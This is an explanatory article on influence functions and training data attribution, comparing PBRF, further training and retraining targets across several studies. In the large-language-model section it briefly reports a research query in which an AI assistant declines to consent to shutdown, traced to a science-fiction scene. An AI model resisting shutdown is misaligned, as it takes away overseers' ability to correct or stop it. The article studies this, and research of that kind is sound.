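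| Influence function against | Two hidden layers | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBRF | 0.98 (0.99) | 0.93 (0.52) | 0.99 (0.99) | 0.98 (0.77) | 0.81 (0.76) |
| Warm start | 0.22 (0.35) | 0.32 (0.25) | 0.51 (0.58) | −0.28 (−0.51) | 0.02 (0.09) |
| Cold start | −0.55 (0.01) | −0.19 (0.12) | −0.16 (−0.08) | 0.45 (−0.07) | 0.09 (−0.06) |

With 20 removals, two unrelated sets of numbers will show a correlation beyond ±0.44 about one time in twenty. Most of the cold-start and warm-start correlations are therefore compatible with no relation, and they cannot show which of the two is closer to the influence function. A few extreme examples probably produced the −0.55, since the rank correlation for the same network is 0.01, and an appendix gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same network. The −0.55 therefore does not mean that the formula predicts the wrong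 sign. The PBRF correlations are much too high to be due to chance, though the rank correlation for LeNet is only 0.52.

The result does not depend on the Gauss-Newton matrix either. Bae and colleagues also computed influence estimates with the ordinary Hessian, in networks with two hidden layers on four datasets. The Pearson correlation between these estimates and the PBRF ranged from 0.85 to 0.98, while their correlation with cold-start retraining ranged from −0.19 to −0.01.

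In further tests on one MNIST network, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five differences. Wider networks had less linearisation error. Depth had no strong effect, contrary to what Basu and colleagues found. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap, so the good match for single examples does not extend to the removal of large groups.

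### Large language models

The PBRF gave researchers a reference value for models that are too expensive to retrain repeatedly. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) computed influence scores for four Anthropic language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. They considered adding a copy of a training sequence instead of removing one, which changes the sign before the example's loss from minus to plus. To first order, adding and removing a copy have equal and opposite effects.

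The matrix G for such a model has too many entries to store, so they replaced it with an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats each layer separately, builds the layer's part of G from two much smaller matrices, and then corrects its estimate of the curvature in each direction. They applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights, and set the damping to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer.

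Their first experiment tested the influence estimates against the PBRF. On small regression and image datasets, they trained networks, optimised the PBRF objective until it converged, and compared the result with the estimates for 500 random training examples. For the language model with 810 million weights, they approximated the PBRF with many optimisation steps. They could not be confident of solving this problem accurately for large models, so the reference value has its own error.

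EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA, the standard iterative method, and took much less time when there were several test queries. Both matched it better than the dot product of the training example's gradient and the query's gradient, which ignores curvature. Grosse and colleagues did not run this comparison on the three larger models.

They then used the scores to study how models generalise. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down. For the model with 810 million weights, the most influential training sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the model with 52 billion weights, the top sequence was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a ship's computer called Hal learns that its crew is leaving. They took this as evidence that the model was imitating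 themes from its training data.

An influence score of 1 for a training sequence means that another copy of it would raise the log-probability of the reply by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. In the eight queries plotted, no sequence scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. The scores estimate how the finished weights would respond to the extra copy under a penalty on movement, not what a new training run on the enlarged corpus would produce.

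Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that they tested how well their algorithm matched the PBRF, not how well the PBRF captures what happens in training. They expected influence functions to miss changes that involve several layers at once, such as the formation of induction heads, small mechanisms that let a transformer continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. The same caution applies to their finding that a training sequence had almost no influence when its phrases came in the opposite order to those in the query, for instance when "George Washington" came before "first President of the United States" in the training sequence but after it in the query. They noted that a full training run might still learn to generalise across word order in a way that the local formula does not capture.

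### A more accurate solver

If the influence function has a well-defined target, researchers can reduce the error in reaching it. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, worked on the solver. LiSSA computes the product of (G + λI)⁻¹ and a gradient v by repeating a simple update:

u ← u − α (G + λI) u + α v

When the update stops changing u, (G + λI)u equals v, so u is the required product. The step size α must be small enough for the updates to converge in the direction with the largest curvature, so progress is very slow where the curvature is small. Starting from zero with α = 0.1, the component of u along a direction with a damped curvature of 1 reaches 99 per cent of its final value in about 44 updates. With a damped curvature of 0.001, it reaches only about 10 per cent after 1,000. Stopping early therefore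 shrinks the response most in flat directions, as extra damping would.

EK-FAC is fast, but its simplifying assumptions introduce an error that more computation does not reduce. Wang and colleagues combined EK-FAC with LiSSA in an algorithm called ASTRA. It applies EK-FAC's approximate inverse to each update, so that steep and flat directions converge at more similar speeds. If ASTRA starts from zero with a step size of 1 and the same damping as EK-FAC, its first update gives exactly the EK-FAC estimate, and later updates correct it. Wang and colleagues needed hundreds of updates, while LiSSA can take thousands.

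Influence scores can be tested against retraining with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. ASTRA's influence functions had an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the influence scores from several models trained with different random seeds often raised this to 0.6. In the experiment with a convolutional network, the averaged scores had an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Good estimates required the parts of the response in low-curvature directions.

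This is compatible with the tiny solver errors that Bae and colleagues found. Their errors were small because they ran LiSSA for 5,000 or 10,000 updates, repeated it five times and tuned its scale for each model. An approximation that uses less compute can be much less accurate.

Bae and colleagues found almost no correlation between influence estimates and the results of retraining from scratch (a cold start), whereas Wang and colleagues found a moderate one. The most likely explanation is the number of examples removed, since retraining on a random subset leaves out many at once and its effect is easier to distinguish from the noise between runs. If so, the near-zero cold-start correlations overstate the difference between retraining from scratch and the local response.

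### Is the PBRF a target or a definition of success?

Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF is tailored to influence functions. The objection has some merit, because Bae and colleagues built the PBRF's objective from the practical formula's damping, Gauss-Newton matrix and use of unconverged weights. The formula is therefore a linear approximation to the PBRF by construction, so the two must agree for a small enough change in an example's weight, whatever the network has learned.

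The same construction would justify other methods too. If we delete the first term of the PBRF objective, only the example's loss and the damping penalty remain. The linearised solution is then θˢ + (ε/λ) ∇L(z, θˢ), and multiplying the shift by a test gradient gives the plain gradient dot product. Dot products therefore accurately capture how the weights change when no term keeps the other predictions from changing. Grosse and colleagues found that dot products match the PBRF less well, which shows that they estimate the PBRF poorly but cannot show that they are a poor way to attribute behaviour. The retrieved text is better evidence for that. For the model with 810 million weights, the top sequences from EK-FAC clearly shared words with the query, while those from dot products had no noticeable connection to it.

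Two replies have some force. First, the PBRF's construction guarantees agreement with influence functions only for very small changes in an example's weight. The experiments removed the whole weight and optimised the full nonlinear objective, so the correlations could have been low, and in LeNet the rank correlation was not especially high. Second, the PBRF can be useful even if it is not the right account of influence. Bae and colleagues wanted a well-defined quantity against which to compare algorithms, such as different solvers, and the comparison of EK-FAC with LiSSA uses it this way. A target made to fit the formula is an advantage for this purpose. But high agreement with the PBRF then shows only that an algorithm computes the formula accurately, and a separate argument is needed for why the PBRF matters.

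Readers on online forums have argued that someone who wants to explain a model's behaviour wants to know what the model would have been without the example. One commenter pointed out that a model that learns an example and is later pushed to do badly on it is not the same as a model that never saw it. In the two-weight model, for instance, once training has reached (1, 1), the PBRF leaves the weights there for every value of λ, although a cold start without the memorised pair would lose the second prediction.

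The usual reply is that many uses of attribution never needed exact leave-one-out results. Bae and colleagues argue this and report a small test in which PBRF scores helped to find mislabelled digits. Another forum writer suggested that the local answer still shows what kind of information the model takes from a certain type of text, even if it misses data that mattered only at some turning point in training. This defence is reasonable for research on pretrained language models, where retraining is infeasible, but it does not support a claim that the model would have behaved differently if a document had been left out of its training data.

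A harder problem is that damping can change which training example scores highest. Suppose a test point has a gradient of 1 in each of two directions. One training example has a gradient of 1 in the first direction, where the curvature is 1, so with damping λ its score is proportional to 1/(1 + λ). Another has a gradient of 0.1 in the second direction, where the curvature is 0.01, so its score is proportional to 0.1/(0.01 + λ). At λ = 0.001, the second example scores about nine times as high as the first. At λ = 0.1 they score the same, and at λ = 1 the first scores about five times as high as the second.

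The PBRF is thus a family of targets, one for each λ, and nothing in the objective favours any of them. Some damping is necessary for the answer to exist, as the two-weight model shows. More damping also makes the influence function agree better with the PBRF, because it reduces the linearisation and solver errors, but it increases the proximity gap. At λ = 10 in the two-weight model, the influence function and the PBRF give almost identical answers, and both are nearly unchanged from the trained weights. Stronger damping can therefore produce a high correlation with the PBRF while making the PBRF a less informative target. The finding by Wang and colleagues that flat directions matter for predicting retraining also suggests this, since damping suppresses those directions most.

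Bae and colleagues used fixed values of λ, 0.001 for most models and 0.01 for the transformer, while Grosse and colleagues set λ for each layer based on its average curvature. The two groups therefore measured correlations with different versions of the PBRF, and neither set of experiments establishes which amount of damping is best for a particular use.

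## What does further training of the finished model measure, and how long does the answer hold?

Bae and colleagues mentioned a simpler way than the PBRF to isolate an example's effect, which is to continue training the finished model twice, once with the example and once without it, and take the difference. Wei and colleagues call this comparison further training and treat it as a target in its own right. It uses the ordinary training loss and an ordinary optimiser, so its definition doesn't depend on the influence-function formula.

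### Working from the final model only

Wei and colleagues sort attribution problems by what the investigator has besides the training data. An investigator with the training algorithm can retrain on different subsets and compare the results. One with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training, can follow an example's effect through the run. In the final-model-only setting, the investigator has only the data and the finished weights. The scores describe the training algorithm in the first case, one particular run in the second, and the model that people will use in the third.

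An investigator who has only the final model can't "go back in time", as Wei and colleagues put it, so the question becomes how sensitive the model is to training examples rather than how much they contributed to it. They say the same applies to a developer who has the training algorithm but lacks the resources to rerun it.

All three settings assume that the investigator has the training data and can leave examples out of it, but outsiders often lack this data for public models. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) distinguishes model developers from "external attributors" and concludes that what an outsider can attribute depends largely on what the developer discloses.

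### Two runs and two corrections

Let θˢ be the finished weights and D the training set. Let W(D, ξ) be the weights after further training on D from θˢ, where ξ stands for the random choices in that training, mainly the order of the examples. If g is the output of interest, the score of an example z is

score(z) = average over ξ of [ g(W(D without z, ξ)) − g(W(D, ξ)) ]

When g is the loss on a test point, a positive score means the loss is higher without the example, so the example helped.

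The subtraction corrects for the effect of unfinished training, which Bae and colleagues built the PBRF to avoid. Suppose the two-weight model from earlier sections stopped training at (0.5, 0.5) and the experimenter continues with a step size of 1. With both pairs, each step moves both weights halfway to 1. Without the second pair, w₁ still moves halfway to 1 but w₂ stays at 0.5. The change in w₁ is the same in both runs and cancels, so only the prediction for the removed pair has a nonzero score.

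| Further steps | Prediction for (0, 1), both pairs | Without the second pair | Score | First-order estimate | Influence function, no damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.5 | −0.375 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.969 | 0.5 | −0.469 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 0.5 | −0.498 | −2 | −0.5 |

If the original training had reached (1, 1), the score would be zero after any number of steps, as it would be for any warm start from that point. A reviewer of the paper raised the same problem, that sensitivity may be hard to measure once a model has saturated on an example.

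The other correction is the average over ξ. Two runs that see the examples in different orders end with different weights, and that difference can be larger than the effect of one example, so Wei and colleagues average out the order. They believe earlier comparisons of this kind, including those by Bae and colleagues and Basu and colleagues, did not average over repeated runs of further training.

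### Where the gradient formulas come from

Further training needs at least one extra run for every example, and many more with averaging. Wei and colleagues show that several cheaper methods approximate it when the weights move only a little. Let d be the change in the weights. Near θˢ, the training loss is approximately

J(θˢ) + ∇J(θˢ)ᵀ d + ½ dᵀ H d + (λ/2) ‖d‖²

The last term is the damping penalty, which keeps d small enough for the approximation to hold.

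The first-order version leaves out the term with H. The minimum is then at d = −∇J/λ with all the data, and at d = −(∇J − ∇L(z)/N)/λ without the example. In the difference, ∇J cancels:

d(without z) − d(with z) = ∇L(z, θˢ)/(Nλ)

Multiplying by the gradient of g gives the dot product of the test and training gradients, up to the constant 1/λ. Because ∇J cancels, the dot product needs no correction for unfinished training. A run of T short steps with learning rate η moves the weights by about −ηT∇J, so 1/λ corresponds to ηT. The fifth column of the table uses this rule. It gives the exact score after one step and then overshoots, because it does not account for how the removed pair's pull weakens as w₂ approaches 1.

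The second-order version keeps H. For a reduction ε in the example's weight, the difference between the two runs is approximately

ε (H + λI)⁻¹ [ ∇L(z, θˢ) + ∇²L(z, θˢ) d_all ]

where d_all is the change that further training on all the data would make. If the model has converged, d_all is zero and the formula is the familiar damped influence function. Wei and colleagues derive the longer formula without assuming that the loss is convex or that training has finished, but they drop the d_all term in their experiments, as earlier methods did.

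In the two-weight model, the longer formula does worse than the short one at predicting the effect of complete removal. Further training on both pairs moves w₂ by 0.5, so the bracket becomes −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 and the formula predicts no effect. That is correct for a small reduction in weight, but for complete removal the correct answer is −0.5, which the short formula happens to give.

### How well the formulas predict further training

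Wei and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets. They trained networks with two hidden layers on four datasets of tabular data: two small regression problems (concrete strength and building energy use), credit data from the company FICO, and US census data for predicting income. They also trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews in the SST-2 dataset.

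They left out 100 random training examples from each tabular dataset and 50 from each of the other two datasets. They repeated every further-training run with 100 seeds, at a tenth of the original learning rate. To remove an example, they subtracted 1/n of its loss from every batch, where n is the number of training examples. This cancels the example's average weight, and the result doesn't depend on which batch the example would have been in. The BERT runs alone took about 1,000 GPU-hours for 50 examples.

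On some datasets, subtracting the output of the run on the full data left a shift common to all examples, which changed from epoch to epoch and made the results noisy. The main results instead use the average output of all the leave-one-out runs as the baseline. Each score then measures how an example differs from the average left-out example, which removes any effect they all share.

They compared the estimated and measured scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores have the same pattern apart from scale and 0 when they are unrelated. The results differed by type of method:

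- The gradient dot product started among the highest of all and then declined as further training continued.
- DataInf, a method that uses an approximate form of the curvature, behaved almost exactly like the dot product, with a cosine similarity between the two typically above 0.95.
- Influence functions from iterative solvers such as LiSSA held steady or improved with more training, but never reached the dot product's peak.
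- LiSSA did worse with the full Hessian than with the Gauss-Newton version.

This matches the two-weight table, where the first-order estimate is exact at the start and the influence function is nearly exact at the end. But the pattern doesn't always hold. When Wei and colleagues used the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent for further training, the influence functions also peaked and declined on the two regression problems.

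Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-10 and SST-2, where the measured scores were unusually distributed. On SST-2, almost all the scores were close to zero, with one or two large values, and nearly every test sentence had the same two most influential training examples. A method that spreads its scores more evenly will match these poorly. Wei and colleagues concede that on these two datasets the gradient methods may not resemble further training at all. This weakens their case that the methods are better suited to the final-model-only setting, since people most want to use them on images and text.

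Averaging over more seeds always raised the agreement, with most of the gain in the first 10 or 20, so noise in single runs had hidden part of the relationship. On the two regression problems, the scores had close to zero similarity to the results of leave-one-out retraining from scratch. At least on those datasets, the formulas predicted how the finished model responded to further training but not the effect of retraining from scratch.

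### A nearby solution that training may not reach

Because the first-order scores decline, it is unclear whether any formula computed at the finished weights can predict a long run. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examined five assumptions behind influence functions in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* and concluded that four can be repaired.

Their Theorem 1 does not assume convexity, only that the Hessian at the trained weights has an inverse, which means no direction has exactly zero curvature. Under that assumption, for every small enough change in an example's weight, there is exactly one nearby point where the gradient of the changed loss equals the gradient of the original loss at the trained weights. As the example's weight changes, this point moves at the rate the influence function gives. If the trained weights are a local minimum,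 the nearby point is a local minimum of the changed loss. The theorem does not require the gradients to be zero, so it also covers models that haven't converged.

Large networks commonly have directions in weight space with zero or near-zero curvature, and Schioppa and colleagues handle this by holding the weights fixed in those directions. A more serious limit is that the theorem proves only that a nearby solution exists, and training on the changed loss may not reach it.

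A model with one weight x shows why. Start at x = 0 and let the change in the data add a small constant push of 0.001 to a loss with curvature c, so that the loss is cx²/2 − 0.001x. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent gives these positions:

| Curvature c | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | Nearby point with zero slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00065 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
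| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | none |
| −1 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 13.8 | −0.001 |

With positive curvature, training goes where the influence function predicts. With negative curvature, the theorem still applies and the formula gives −0.001, but training moves the other way and speeds up. In a real network, the curvature would change long before x reached 13.8. Negative curvature is not rare. In their ResNet, the most negative curvature was about −5, while the regularisation was on the order of 0.0001, much too small to offset it. This may also be why the full Hessian did worse than the Gauss-Newton version in the experiments by Wei and colleagues, since the Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative curvature.

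A test with the wrong numerical solver could also make influence functions look worse than they are. Schioppa and colleagues first computed influence scores with the conjugate gradient method, a common choice that assumes positive curvature everywhere, and the scores had no predictive power. Switching to the related conjugate residual method, which does not need this assumption, fixed the problem.

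### How two training runs drift apart

The assumption that Schioppa and colleagues could not repair is that the change in the final weights stays roughly proportional to the change in the data. Their Theorem 3 bounds the distance between two runs of stochastic gradient descent that start from the same weights and use the same batches, where one run changes an example's weight by ε. If S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, then

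distance ≤ C ε S (1 + e^(2AS))

C limits how much the change in weight alters the gradient, and A limits how fast the loss and its gradient vary as the weights move. The bound grows exponentially with S. With A = 1, it rises from about 8.4Cε at S = 1 to about 110,000Cε at S = 5.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that the first-order formula stops being valid as training continues, though the theorem alone doesn't prove that. For a run of any fixed length, the bound is proportional to ε, so the formula remains accurate for a small enough change in an example's weight. But that change must shrink exponentially as the run gets longer, while removing an example is a change of fixed size. An upper bound also can't show that the runs actually diverge, so Schioppa and colleagues measured the divergence.

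They took partly trained models, a BERT on SST-2 and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and continued training each with and without extra weight on 16 examples. The distance between the runs grew exponentially with S, at a faster rate first and then a slower one. In the slower phase of the BERT runs, the logarithm of the distance rose almost linearly with S, with a slope between 30 and 130 depending on ε. At the learning rate of 0.00001 they used to train BERT, a slope of 100 would double the distance about every 700 steps.

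Next they tested how long influence scores remain useful. They computed scores at a checkpoint for 32 training examples and 16 test examples. They continued training while subtracting one hundredth of one training example's loss at every step, and correlated the scores with the actual changes in test loss after each step. They repeated this nine times with different examples.

For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then quickly dropped and fluctuated around zero. For ResNet it was never high. The dot product peaked at 0.3 and took longer to fade. A later BERT checkpoint gave the same pattern, and the correlation faded more slowly with plain gradient descent than with Adam.

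The large change to the loss in this test probably exaggerates the fading. Each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 has an average weight of 1/50,000 in the loss, so subtracting a hundredth of an image's loss is about 500 times stronger than removing the image. Training then pushes the model to do badly on that image, and a first-order formula should fail sooner for such a large change. Wei and colleagues subtracted only 1/n and still found that the first-order scores declined, so the size of the change can't be the whole explanation.

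*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) found similar limits in methods that follow a change through every update. Each step adds an error that grows with the learning rate, and the errors accumulate through the end of training. When few steps remained, the estimated rankings were nearly perfect at all three learning rates tested, including those where estimates over the full run were noisy.

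Wang and colleagues found that influence functions predicted the results of retraining on random subsets moderately well. Schioppa and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that nobody should judge influence functions by retraining from scratch.

### One step, five steps and a new minimum

Strongly convex models remove most of these complications, and Li and colleagues used one to show that the number of steps changes the answer even when every quantity is exact or nearly so. They describe any influence score by three choices, which they call an influence specification:

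- the behaviour, such as the loss on a test image or the model's raw score for one class
- the intervention, such as removing an example or raising its weight
- the counterfactual training process, which produces the changed model, for example by retraining or by a single gradient step

The influence is the average change in the behaviour between the original model and the changed one.

In their logistic regression on FashionMNIST, they varied one choice at a time and compared the rankings of 1,000 training images for each of 1,000 test images. They repeated the comparison of training processes in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. This table shows how other responses compared with the exact response to a single gradient step:

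| Model | Compared with one step | Kendall's τ | Shared top 5 per cent | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, FashionMNIST | Five steps | 0.957 | 91% | 99% |
| Logistic regression, FashionMNIST | Inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 38% | 52% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Five steps | 0.970 | 99% | 99.5% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Inverse Hessian | 0.058 | 28% | 53% |

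The rankings after one and five steps were almost the same. In the convolutional network too, the inverse-Hessian ranking was nearly unrelated to the one-step ranking. The signs agreed about half the time. The highest-ranked images overlapped more than the roughly 5 per cent expected from two unrelated rankings, so an investigator who looks only at the top of the list would see some agreement that τ does not show.

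Curvature explains the gap. The learning rate was 0.1 and the damping was 0.01. If the example's push acts at every step, five steps move the weights 4.1 times as far as one step in a direction with curvature 1, and 5 times as far in a direction with curvature 0.0001. These factors are nearly equal, so the ranking barely changes. The inverse-Hessian response is 9.9 times the single step in the first direction and 990 times in the second, so examples that act on flat directions move to the top of the ranking.

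The inverse-Hessian response is thus closer to the end of a long process than to its beginning. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) likewise derive influence functions as a limit of unrolling, which follows a change in the data through every update. Their derivation does not require convexity.

The other two choices also changed the rankings. When Li and colleagues replaced the test loss with the raw score for one class, τ between the two rankings was 0.408. Replacing it with the margin over the strongest competing class gave 0.747. They also compared removing an image with increasing its weight by different amounts. The agreement fell from the earlier 0.980, for a very slight increase, to 0.771 for an increase of 0.1, which is the weight of 2,000 extra copies if the loss is averaged over the 20,000 training images.

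In the CIFAR-10 network, removing examples and giving them more weight produced unrelated rankings, with τ of −0.052 and 0.060. The signs matched for only 5 and 11 per cent of the examples, far less than chance. Unfinished training may be the cause. If the extra optimisation lowers the test loss whether an example is removed or given more weight, then flipping the sign of the removal effect to make the two comparable will almost always give them opposite signs. Subtracting the change in loss from a run on the unchanged data, as Wei and colleagues do, would remove this shared shift.

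"Local response" therefore refers to several targets. One gradient step, 500 more epochs, a new minimum and the PBRF all start from or stay near the trained weights, but they can rank the same examples differently.

### Choosing the amount of further training

Wei and colleagues leave open how much further training is right. The effect of one example may be too small to measure after too little training, and the result may no longer describe the given model after too much. They suggest that the range in which the Taylor expansions work well could give a partial answer. Like the PBRF, this approach has the weakness of choosing the target to suit the formulas. A formula that predicts ten steps well and a thousand badly has a limited range, and someone who needs to know about a thousand steps needs a better formula.

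Damping acts much like stopping training early. The rule that 1/λ corresponds to ηT also holds for the influence function in flat directions, so choosing the damping λ amounts to choosing a training length ηT.

A mismatch between damping and training length may explain part of why influence functions never reached the dot product's peak. Wei and colleagues used a damping of 0.01 for LiSSA on every dataset. Their learning rate for further training on the FICO data was 0.0001, and at that rate a damping of 0.01 corresponds to a million steps. They trained for at most 200 epochs in batches of 128, which would take a million steps only if the dataset had 640,000 examples, and the FICO set is far smaller. The influence function therefore predicted the effect of a much longer run than the one they measured. They found that agreement increased with more damping, and they suggest using damping to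 interpolate between first- and second-order methods.

The most defensible choice is to match the length of the run to its use. Schioppa and colleagues correct wrong predictions with at most 50 steps of fine-tuning, so for that purpose the response after 50 steps is the relevant one. If there is no planned use, they recommend reporting accuracy as a function of the number of steps instead of a single figure. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) similarly notes that when a method sums an example's effect over a stretch of training, the score is defined only for a named window of steps. Reports should also name the optimiser, since Adam and plain gradient descent gave different patterns in both sets of experiments.

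Even when the run is fully specified, the measurement assumes that the rest of the data stays the same. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers learners whose behaviour determines what data they receive next. Removing one example can change everything such a learner later trains on, so a comparison on a fixed dataset omits part of the example's effect. The omitted part can grow over a longer run.

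## What does retraining measure when the same data can give different models?

Retraining on the same dataset can produce different models. The initial weights are random, and so is the order of the data, which determines which examples share a batch. Engineers usually control both with a seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Hardware adds a smaller source of variation. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in different orders on different runs, and because it rounds after each addition, the totals can differ in their last digits. Small differences like these can grow, as Schioppa and colleagues found when they measured how quickly two nearly identical runs diverge.

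Suppose w₂ in the two-weight model from earlier sections starts at a random value, set by the seed, instead of 0. With both training pairs, every run still ends at (1, 1). Without the second pair, the loss doesn't depend on w₂, so training leaves w₂ where it started. The prediction for the input (0, 1) might then be 0.3 in one run and −0.2 in another. Removing the second pair therefore changes the prediction by −0.7 or −1.2, depending on the seed.

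### Reducible and irreducible error

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the error of an attribution method into two parts. Let f be the output of a model trained on some dataset, let f̂ be the method's prediction of it, and let E stand for the average over seeds. Then

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

A better method could reduce the first part by bringing f̂ closer to the average output. The second part is the variance between seeds, which can differ between datasets but does not depend on the attribution method, so a better method cannot reduce it.

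Suppose three training runs without one example give test losses of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. Their mean is 0.50 and their variance is about 0.0067. A method that predicts 0.52 has a reducible error of 0.0004 and an average squared error of about 0.0071. Predicting the mean exactly would lower the average squared error only to 0.0067.

Now suppose the mean loss with all the data is 0.49, with the same variance. Removing the example raises the loss by 0.01 on average, but the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.08. If the losses are normally distributed, comparing one run with the example to one without would give the wrong sign for the effect about 46 per cent of the time. The experimenter would need about 530 runs on each dataset for the effect to be twice its standard error.

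### Attribution scores as distributions

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often this noise hides the effect of an example. They treated the leave-one-out score as a random variable, the difference in loss between two randomly drawn models, one trained with the example and one without it.

They used small datasets so they could test every pair of a training image and a test image. One had 150 training and 900 test images of three handwritten digits, and the other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. They trained ten models on each version of the data and kept each model's last five checkpoints, which gave 50 samples per version. They varied the initial weights in one set of runs, and fixed them and varied the batches in another. They then computed a p-value for each pair, the probability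 of an average effect at least as large as the measured one if the true average were zero.

The table gives the mean p-value over all pairs for a two-layer convolutional network. Gradient cosine is the dot product of the two gradients after each is scaled to length 1.

| Data | What varied | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence function | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three digits | Initial weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
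| Three digits | Batches | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initial weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batches | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.236 |

Initial weights were the larger source of noise. With the initial weights fixed, almost every training digit had a consistent effect on almost every test digit. Noise also increased with model complexity. On the digits, with varying batches, adding a third layer raised the mean p-value for leave-one-out retraining from 0.025 to 0.370. It was 0.786 for a vision transformer in which training adjusted only about 600,000 added weights.

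If no image had any effect, the p-values from a well-calibrated test would average 0.5. The value of 0.692 is well above that, so these figures are more useful for comparing settings than as exact probabilities. The gradient cosine was much more stable across seeds than the retraining effect it was supposed to predict, but that stability doesn't make it accurate, and Nguyen and colleagues call it overconfident.

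Most of the experiments had some pairs with low noise, but these were rare. Nguyen and colleagues advise researchers to estimate the variance of an attribution score as well as its mean, and to trust and evaluate scores only for low-noise pairs. They conclude that attribution is unusable in settings with no such pairs.

This advice makes sense if the target is retraining, but a pair whose retraining effect is noisy can have a clear local response. In the two-weight model with a random start, the retraining effect of the second pair varies with the seed, while its local response at (1, 1) is zero for every seed.

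Nguyen and colleagues also found that the mean scores from influence functions and gradient dot products did not correlate with the mean leave-one-out effects. The scores did correlate with the effect of one additional training step on the example, which supports the view that these methods measure a local change. The lack of correlation with retraining is weaker evidence for this view, because an average over ten independent runs may still be mostly noise.

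### Averaging over many models

One remedy is to define the target as an average over the random choices in training. The expected retraining effect of an example is then the mean output of models trained without it minus the mean output of models trained with it. With n runs on each dataset, the standard error of the estimate is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

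Datamodels, which Ilyas and other researchers introduced in 2022, use training runs more efficiently than leave-one-out retraining. The experimenter draws many random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each and records the output of interest. The experimenter then fits a regression that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset, and each example's coefficient is its score. With 1,000 training examples and 10,000 runs, leave-one-out retraining allows only ten runs per example. With datamodels, if each subset contains a random half of the data, about 5,000 runs include any given example and 5,000 leave it out. This adds variation, however, because the rest of the data also changes from one subset to the next.

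The regression has one coefficient per training example, so fitting it for a dataset of 50,000 images takes at least 50,000 runs unless the experimenter assumes that most coefficients are zero.

Training on random subsets also changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose the training set of the two-weight model contains the first pair twice, the weights start at zero, and each example is in a subset with probability one half. Removing one copy from the full dataset changes nothing, so leave-one-out retraining gives each copy a score of 0. In a random subset, the second copy is missing half the time, and then the prediction for the input (1, 0) depends entirely on whether the first copy is included. The datamodel therefore gives each copy a score of 0.5. This is arguably the better answer for someone who wants to know which data the model learned something from, but 0 is the right answer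 for someone who plans to delete exactly one copy.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Wang and colleagues used to test their solver, also relies on retraining on random subsets, and seed noise limits it too. If the average output varies as much between subsets as single runs vary between seeds, even a perfect prediction of the average has a correlation of only about 0.71 with single runs. Averaging five runs per subset raises the limit to 0.91. An LDS of 0.5 can therefore result from a poor attribution method or from noisy retraining results.

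This averaging requires many training runs. To evaluate attribution methods on small fully connected networks, Mlodozeniec and colleagues drew 20 subsets, each with a tenth of the data removed, and trained 50 models on each. That took 1,000 retraining runs for one setting, plus 50 on the full data.

The average also describes a training procedure rather than a particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that it predicts how a newly trained model would behave on average, while people often want to know what an example did to the model they have. Their method, MAGIC, avoids this problem by fixing the seed. In the two-weight model, if the starting value of w₂ averages 0, the expected effect of removing the second pair is −1, but the effect may not be −1 in any single run.

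### Predicting how the distribution shifts

An average can also miss important effects. Suppose w₂ is equally likely to start at 0.5 or 1.5. With the second pair, the prediction for the input (0, 1) is always 1. Without it, the prediction is 0.5 or 1.5, with a mean of 1. The expected retraining effect is therefore zero, even though all the runs agree only because of the pair.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose distributional attribution, which aims to predict how removing examples changes the whole distribution of trained models. An example's influence is the difference between the output distributions with and without it, and the researcher chooses how to measure that difference. The shift in the mean gives the expected retraining effect. Other options are the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move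 to match the other. In the example above, the mean shift is 0, the variance rises by 0.25 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.5.

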